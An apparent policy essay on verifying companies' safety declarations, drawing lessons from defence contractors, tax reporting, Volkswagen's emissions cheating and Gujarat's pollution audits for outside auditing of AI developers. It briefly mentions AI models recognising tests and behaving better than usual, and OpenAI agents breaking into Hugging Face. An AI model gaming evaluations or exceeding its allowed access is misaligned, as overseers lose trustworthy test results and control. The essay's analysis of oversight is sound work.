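Potomac Officers Club's *Defense contractors not doing enough to protect CUI, auditor says* reports that a 2022 audit of academic and research contractors found that contracting officers had not verified compliance. The audit also found that the department's rule on checking covered only contracts awarded or modified after the November 2020 date. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) recommended that officers use their existing authority to assess the older contracts as well. It also told them to verify particular controls, again including multifactor authentication.

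Putting a number on compliance made false declarations much easier to prove. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle a case about its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the correct score was minus 142, a difference of 246 points on a scale that spans 313. The company corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

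In a case against Georgia Tech, the government alleged that the university had submitted a score of 98 for its whole campus, although it had no campus-wide system that the score could describe. According to the complaint, the score belonged to a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment. The university's research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025 without a finding of liability. An AI developer could similarly publish a careful assessment of a model configuration that no customer uses.

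The government brought these cases under the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute that penalises knowingly false claims for federal money. Defendants can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. People with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. When the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne settled a cybersecurity case for $9 million in 2022, its former head of cybersecurity received $2.61 million. Such rewards make detection more likely than it would be if the government relied on its inspectors alone. The settlements can't show how common false scores are, because they leave out both honest contractors and those that were never caught.

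The department has meanwhile decided that self-assessment is not enough for much of this work. It began phasing in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in November 2025. Under CMMC, companies with only basic contract information still assess themselves each year. Many of those with more sensitive information need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years, and government assessors examine the most sensitive cases. A senior official at each company must also affirm every year that it still complies. Wider use of outside certificates is scheduled for November 2026, almost nine years after the deadline for contractors to meet the standard.

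Under certification, the government relied on assessors instead of trusting contractors directly, but it was again slow to check whether that trust was justified. Shaw's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* describes a 2025 audit which found that the Department of Defense had not effectively applied its procedures for making sure that assessment organisations met all the requirements before it authorised them.

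### Taxpayers with and without a second witness

Unlike the chemical industry and defence contractors, income tax offers a clean comparison between claims that outsiders can check and claims they can't, because the same form contains both. An American employer reports each employee's wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and withholds tax from them, but the IRS has to rely on a self-employed plumber's own report for much of what the plumber earns.

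The IRS estimates misreporting from detailed audits of sampled returns, with an allowance for income that the auditors probably missed. An older set of its estimates, *Tax Gap Figures*, sorts income by how much the IRS hears about it from somebody other than the taxpayer:

| What others tell the IRS | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | Income from one's own small business | 53.9% |
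| Something | Capital gains | 8.6% |
| Most of it | Interest and dividends | 4.5% |
| Most of it, and they withhold the tax | Wages | 1.2% |

The contrast persisted in the IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), where misreporting was 1% for wages and 55% for nonfarm sole proprietors' income. In *Tax Gap*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also names limited third-party reporting as one cause of unpaid tax.

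The biggest drop in the table comes at the first step, when the IRS goes from receiving almost no information from third parties to receiving some. Partial information may therefore help a good deal, even if it isn't enough to reconstruct the taxpayer's accounts. A taxpayer who doesn't know exactly what the IRS has been told takes a risk with every omission.

The IRS projected that Americans would fail to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, including $539 billion they had understated on returns filed on time. They would still pay 85% of what they owed voluntarily and on time. This doesn't show that people mostly tell the truth when left alone, because employers and banks report so much of the underlying income to the IRS. But sole proprietors still report almost half of their income, even though many could probably get away with reporting less, because some are honest or overestimate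 the risk of being caught.

People inclined to cheat might choose to be self-employed, which could explain some of the difference between the plumber and the employee. Some of the misreporting will also be honest error, because small-business accounts are more complicated. A Danish experiment addresses the first explanation fairly well. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority and a representative sample of over 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and left the other half unaudited. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning that they might be audited.

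The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Many people had both kinds of income, so differences in character between people can't be the main explanation. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and warning letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was hardly anything to correct.

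The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore mostly "unable". Kleven and colleagues could count only the evasion that auditors could trace, so their figures omit cash that left no record, and the true contrast is probably larger. The letters also show that people respond to the prospect of an audit. A letter costs very little, but it works only while recipients believe that an audit might follow.

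Third-party reports are useful partly because the third party has no reason to support a false figure. An employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so understating them would raise its own tax bill. When both sides would gain from a false figure, as when a builder offers a discount for cash, there tends to be no independent report.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official test. From model year 2009 to 2015, the company sold diesels in the United States as meeting a limit of 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model, and it applies for one largely on the basis of its own test results. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds, so that every manufacturer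 faces the same test and can repeat it.

The sequence also made the test easy to recognise. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, software in the cars tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it switched to a different setting, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

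The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars sold in the United States. In the spring of 2013 the researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on city streets, motorways and mountain roads. Both Volkswagens had passed when the researchers tested them on rollers, but the results published in May 2014 showed that on the road the Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed around or below the limit on the road, so it was hard to blame the Volkswagens' results on the demands of road driving.

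The gap did not yet prove fraud. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that the problem remained. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 because regulators were refusing to certify its next model year, which threatened future sales; a year of technical questions had not produced an admission. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion for the owners of its smaller diesels and for environmental programmes. It had cheated for seven model years despite the risk of large penalties, presumably because the people responsible thought detection was very unlikely.

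Most of the industry's excess emissions came from less blatant methods than this. In another 2014 study, the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that modern European diesels from several manufacturers emitted on average about seven times the EU limit on the road. European rules allowed a car to reduce its emission controls when necessary to protect the engine, and manufacturers interpreted this exception generously. Some designed cars that performed well within the narrow range of temperatures and speeds in the official test and much worse outside it. Regulators and courts have since ruled against several of these designs, but the manufacturers could argue that they had complied. The EU responded by adding a road test for new models in 2017, which is harder to anticipate because traffic, weather and route vary.

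Volkswagen's case qualifies the lesson from income tax. Outsiders had measured an exact quantity all along, but the company knew when the test would take place and what it would involve. Exposing the cheating required someone to measure the same quantity at a time and place the company had not prepared for.

### Does signing a promise make people more honest?

All of these remedies need inspectors, instruments or informants. Signing a declaration would be a far cheaper remedy if it could make people more truthful, and for some years there seemed to be good evidence that it could.

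Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, proposed moving the signature from the end of a form to the top, so that people would think about honesty before filling in the figures. One laboratory experiment paid participants for each puzzle they reported solving. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their result, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment, customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings, and lower mileage meant a lower premium. Customers who signed first appeared to have driven about 10% further, which suggested they had been more honest.

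Attempts to build on the result failed. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020), by Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and colleagues, including all five original authors, reported five new experiments with 4,559 participants and a close repetition of the original laboratory study with 1,235. The position of the signature made no difference in any of them. In 2021 the bloggers at Data Colada, working with anonymous researchers, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Reported mileage was spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, a pattern that real mileage doesn't follow. The journal retracted the 2012 paper, but nobody has publicly established who fabricated the data.

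Promises may still have some effect if they are worded well. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2024), tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played a game in which they earned money and then declared it for income tax, and they could keep more by lying. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no statistically significant effect. Experts and laypeople both failed to predict which oaths would be most effective.

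The participants in this game were individuals with a few pounds or dollars at stake, who took the oath moments before deciding whether to lie. A chief executive signs a safety declaration weeks or months after other people made the relevant decisions, relies on their figures, and may have a billion-dollar launch to protect. Chief executives signed the Responsible Care assessments every year, with no visible improvement in emissions. A signature is more useful when it identifies somebody who can be prosecuted, as it would have under the perjury clause in the vetoed California bill. That benefit comes from the threat of punishment and has little to do with where on the page the person signs.

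### What carries over to AI

In each of these industries, someone could eventually measure the truth, whether in pounds of a chemical, points out of 110, dollars of income or grams per mile, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. King and Lenox noted that their own study depended on unusually elaborate reporting rules, and that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. If AI companies treated their safety frameworks as some chemical companies treated Responsible Care, researchers might never be able to show it. A developer whose framework did reduce the danger would have just as much trouble proving that.

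This difficulty is smaller for some declarations than for others. Training compute is a quantity, like income, and when a developer rents its computing power, the supplier has its own records. A developer with its own data centres is more like the plumber. Someone outside the developer can also confirm that a named test took place, or that an outside evaluator had access for a certain number of days. Nobody else can confirm a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the evidence from tax returns suggests that readers should expect the most distortion in statements of this kind.

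Having so few companies makes inspections easier but statistical studies harder. The Pentagon cannot send assessors to all its contractors, but only six companies signed the White House Accord, and a modest team could visit each of them several times a year. AI developers also resemble nuclear operators more than the chemical industry, because they are a small group that would all suffer from one member's disaster. However, nuclear operators barely competed with one another and had a regulator that could close a plant, whereas AI developers compete intensely and the Accord has no regulator behind it. King and Lenox could estimate the average effect of membership because they had data on 1,500 firms. A similar study of six companies would be impractical, and any of them could argue that its special circumstances make comparison with its rivals unfair.

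AI developers are also highly visible, and their customers, journalists and rivals examine every new model. That should make getting caught more damaging, but visibility does less to make it more likely. Volkswagen was one of the best-known companies in the world, yet an emissions-measuring instrument in the boot of a car exposed its cheating. Anyone can buy a car and test it on the road, and researchers can likewise question a public model in ways its developer didn't foresee. But they can't do this with models that a company uses only internally, and they may not be able to tell which safeguards were switched on during the developer's own tests. In the chemical industry, well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but so were dirtier ones, so a famous developer's signature on a pledge is weak evidence that it is safer than a developer that hasn't signed.

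How companies come to sign may also matter. The facilities Short and Toffel studied followed through less often when they had committed under an explicit threat. Developers that sign a voluntary accord in the hope of avoiding a law are in a somewhat similar position, although the threat they face is general, while the facilities faced the threat of sanctions against them individually. This is a reason to watch closely what signatories do afterwards, since being watched closely also made the facilities more likely to keep their word.

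Part of the defence contractors' regime could apply to AI companies without new legislation. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, including a developer that sells its models to the government. If a contract required safety tests and the developer falsely certified that it had run them, an employee could sue and might receive a share of the recovery. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations but pays them nothing. The False Claims Act would apply only if the false statement was material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. The government could make materiality easier to prove by writing specific safety tests into its contracts and refusing payment when a developer had not done them.

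## Do outside auditors stop false declarations?

Governments often require companies to hire an outside auditor when people don't trust the companies to report on themselves. In most industries the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

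Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits each plant three times a year and measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

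In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the audits they studied worked badly in practice. Regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were presumably inventing at least part of their figures.

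The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment with all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a different arrangement for 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued as before.

| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year |
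| Who re-checks | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| What the auditor gains from accuracy | Nothing | In the second year, a fee between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well its readings matched the colleges' |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the ordinary arrangement, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

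The new arrangement reduced this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator set penalties. It usually threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a reading was just above it, so the worst polluters faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if their readings were reported honestly.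 The emissions result is less certain than the reporting result because it depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Who selects, who pays, who re-checks and who reads the report

The experiment introduced its changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But it's fairly clear why any one of them might have failed alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have competed to be the most lenient, even with a central pool. If the researchers had assigned auditors at the old price, the fee wouldn't have covered the cost of measuring. And if they had raised the fee without adding re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant.

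There is some separate evidence for the effects of bonuses and re-checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants in the ordinary arrangement after the colleges re-checked another client of the same firm, apparently because the firms realised that these plants could be re-checked too. These comparisons were not randomised, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

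Re-checks can be effective without covering every reading. If an auditor invents three readings and somebody independently re-checks each reading with a probability of 20%, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three is re-checked. With ten invented readings, the chance is 89%. One discrepancy might be a measurement error, but an auditor whose figures are consistently too low would stand out.

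Both groups of plants sent their audits to the regulator, so the experiment didn't test how much it matters who receives them. But the fall in emissions would be hard to explain if the regulator hadn't seen the audits. The dirtiest plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator could close them. If the audits had gone only to the plants' managers, the managers would have learned little new.

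Before the experiment, false reports were common despite certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence. This matters for AI because these safeguards are among the easiest to write into law. The new arrangement cost more. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warned that the results might weaken over time if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

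### Security reports and the Delve allegations

The market for software security audits is similar. Before a business entrusts its data to a software supplier, it often asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. The supplier selects and pays the accountant, but the customer relies on the opinion. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, customers have tended to stop asking questions once they have the report.

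Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain such reports. In early 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to be a former client accused it of generating fake ones. According to a summary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), the accuser claimed that Delve's supposedly American auditors were shells for dubious foreign certification firms. Citing leaked documents, the accuser also alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

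Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said it does not issue reports, since independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final version. It attributed the similar wording to standard templates. Its chief executive later blamed a targeted cyberattack and data taken out of context, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He also admitted that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard, and he offered every customer a free re-audit. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with the company.

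These are allegations from an anonymous accuser, and similar wording doesn't prove that nobody tested the controls. But the arrangement Delve itself describes resembles the one in Gujarat. Customers can bring their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. Even if every audit it performs is honest, an auditor in that network has a reason to please both the customer and Delve, which can send it more business. Readers of the finished report can't easily tell how thorough the audit was.

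### How much an AI audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which would show readers how far an auditor has relied on an AI company's word.

At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all developers near the frontier, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception.

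An auditor working at either of the recommended levels could therefore catch mistakes, exaggerations and careless lies, but a company determined to deceive might still succeed. For example, the auditor could compare a published test result with the company's internal logs and still not know whether the logs were complete.

Depending on the level, the auditor might need to interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions. The auditor should also be free to choose its own tests instead of repeating the company's. Because models and the software around them change constantly, the paper proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A clean report on one version would then not cover a version that the company modified a month later.

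Most outside testing has been much narrower than this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) noted that, until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because these arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the risk depends on how well it monitors the model during that time. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

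*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, or for similar organisations. They have a professional interest in more auditing, but they are also well placed to know what evaluators can't see.

### Who selects and pays the auditors of AI companies

The White House Accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Each company chooses its own auditor. When CNBC reported on the Accord in October, the auditors' funding and level of access were still unsettled. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close the plant. The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by the end of 2026.

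Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so the required audits have not begun. A requirement that covers every large developer would avoid one problem with voluntary audits, that careful companies bear costs their rivals escape. But if developers can select, pay and replace their auditors, Illinois will recreate the ordinary arrangement in Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory.

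Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a public registry and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The registry would not assign or pay auditors. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against certain lawsuits. Neither scheme was operating in 2026.

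A registry could keep out unqualified firms and make repeated misconduct easier to notice, but certification did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. Under SB 813, a certificate would have protected the developer in court, so developers who could choose among several certifiers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient one. The attorney general would then have had to monitor the certifiers closely enough to notice which were too lenient.

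In September 2026, before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both schemes have begun, but on different terms.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving this access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic selected all three. It pays Accenture directly but was discussing trial arrangements in which nonprofits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

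Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on any single AI company, but it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A critical report could be awkward for the Accenture employees who sell Anthropic's products, even if Accenture as a whole could easily afford to lose the contract.

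OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. If later phases bring wider access, OpenAI may still fulfil Altman's promise, though late.

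An evaluator that uses its own money and publishes its findings is a clear improvement on the ordinary arrangement in Gujarat, but the company still selects it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each engaged several evaluators, so they could let one repeat a random part of another's work. This would add the re-checks that Gujarat's auditors faced, at a modest cost.

### Objections and replies

Qualified evaluators are scarce. *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes a security specialist who objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, but he still preferred six evaluators to none. Banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

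A small team can achieve more if it doesn't try to review everything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. If the company doesn't know in advance which claims they will examine, it has a reason to be careful with all of them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia and that an accreditation programme help the profession grow. The large consultancies have the staff, but they are also the most likely to do other business with AI companies, which would make them less independent.

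Developers also have legitimate secrets, including commercial information and details that could help somebody build a weapon. Financial auditors, potential buyers of a company and security testers already see sensitive material under strict conditions. An AI auditor could similarly read some documents only on the company's premises, publish a redacted report and give the full version to the board or, in some cases, a regulator. But a company can use the same confidentiality rules to remove an embarrassing finding. An auditor should at least be free to tell the public which claims it could not check and whether the company removed anything from the report.

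Confidentiality rules can also discourage employees from talking to auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with external assessors. Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Written permission to answer evaluators' questions would reduce that uncertainty.

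A harder problem is that nobody has settled what an AI company should be audited against. Gujarat's auditors could compare a reading with a legal limit, but AI auditors have no such limit. They can still check facts, such as whether the company reported all its results or whether a safeguard was switched on. But if auditors only check a company's claims, the company can do better by claiming less. The Accord's audits of whether controls work as intended have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

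Evaluators also need the companies' permission to do their work. METR may pay its own staff, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer lets it in. This gives the developer some of the influence that a fee would. A company might not renew its agreement with an evaluator that publishes a harsh report, and evaluators who worry about this may soften their conclusions without being asked. Their reputations give them some protection from this pressure, since an evaluator known for leniency would be of little use to a company that wants to convince sceptics. Duflo and colleagues thought that reputation could work better in markets with few auditors, but noted that it had not been enough in the United States without regulatory oversight.

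Standard contracts could give evaluators access for several years and let the company end it only for stated reasons. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A regulator could go further and assign the auditors, paid from a pool funded by all developers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already provides part of this arrangement. It allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, so the developer would not choose them.

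## How far have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Outside auditors have barely started working inside AI companies, so most evidence on whether the companies keep their promises comes from researchers who compare those promises with what the companies publish. The resulting scores are mostly low, but a low score doesn't always mean a company broke a promise.

### The White House commitments of 2023

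In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the original text. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own published material showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise. The researchers searched for material up to the end of 2024 and ignored press reports and leaks. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team then discussed the rest.

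A quarter is a high rate of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. One excerpt, for example, mentions only "protecting children". Meta received that point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with 13%, or four points.

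| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change | 35% |
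| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir 0% for this commitment in one place and 100% in another. The difference between the best and worst rows is somewhat artificial. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of these still received full marks for labelling, while companies that had few models of their own to protect could score zero for protecting model weights. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average would be about 47%.

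Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. These two findings are hard to separate because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to have been enough for a high score.

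The Forum publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments, which may have helped its members. Most members also earned a point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, but one point out of thirty accounts for little of the gap. A simpler explanation is that the members are mostly large companies with well-known models and plenty of staff to document them.

### What a score of zero means

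A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it without saying so. The promise may also have been too vague to judge, or may not have applied to the company's business.

Suppose companies had taken 92% of the promised measures to protect model weights but published evidence of only a quarter of those. They would score 23%, the same as if they had taken 23% of the measures and published evidence of them all. Companies also have a good reason for secrecy here, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. The low score therefore shows that the public has little evidence that companies protect their model weights, not that most companies fail to protect them.

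Public reporting is easier to judge because the companies promised to publish. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations that earned the point. The commitment covered only models more powerful than those already available (or, for the later signatories, than their own best model), so some of the other eleven may not have released a model that qualified. Even so, this is probably the most telling result in the study. It also fits the economic argument about disclosure, since describing what a model can do helps to sell it, whereas a safety evaluation may put customers off.

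Asking companies directly can uncover some of what they haven't published. In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out their commitments. Six replied, though their replies were also self-attestations. Wang and colleagues reported that the replies gave a broadly similar picture, with better evidence for red-teaming and watermarking than for information sharing.

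In a more recent survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents, although California law now requires it to report some of them. Without that answer, researchers could only have said that they had found no such policy.

The same index quotes a February 2026 update in which the Frontier Model Forum said its members had "successfully shared" information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum didn't say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were involved, so outsiders can't confirm whether its members fully kept their promise to share it.

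### What the safety frameworks promise

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul gave researchers longer and more specific documents to examine. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

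These scores measure what the companies' documents promise, not whether the companies did it. A company gets credit for writing that it will hire an auditor even if it never does, and gets none for an auditor it hired but didn't mention in its framework. Anthropic's top score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it kept a third of its promises, and a company that kept all of its promises could still score lowest if it promised very little.

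OpenAI followed closely with 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 51%, nearly three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting provisions their competitors already have.

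The weakest areas include some of the most important ones:

- No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed.
- No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped.
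- The median score was 6% for measures to ensure that a model doesn't escape human control.
- All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

That last gap matters for the audits companies have now promised, because nothing in these frameworks stops a company from suppressing a finding it dislikes.

Stelling and colleagues also gave lower scores to wording that leaves the decision to the company, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". This often appeared where a promise would be expensive to keep. No company scored above 50% for committing to halt development when its safeguards prove insufficient. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in certain circumstances. It would be almost impossible to show that a company had broken a promise like this.

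The ranking is less informative than these gaps. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. This is a conflict of interest, though the paper disclosed it. SaferAI scored Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a tracker that looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI graded.

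### Missing and late documents

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, so a missing framework is good evidence of a broken promise. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice may have sent a framework to the European authorities privately, but that wouldn't fulfil a promise to publish one.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. The paper also names six companies that had committed to publishing a framework but hadn't done so. Four of these were original signatories (Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi), and the other two were 01.AI and MiniMax. The remaining original signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear in neither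 group.

Some companies that did publish were late. xAI released its final framework in August 2025, about six months after the deadline, although it had published a draft before that.

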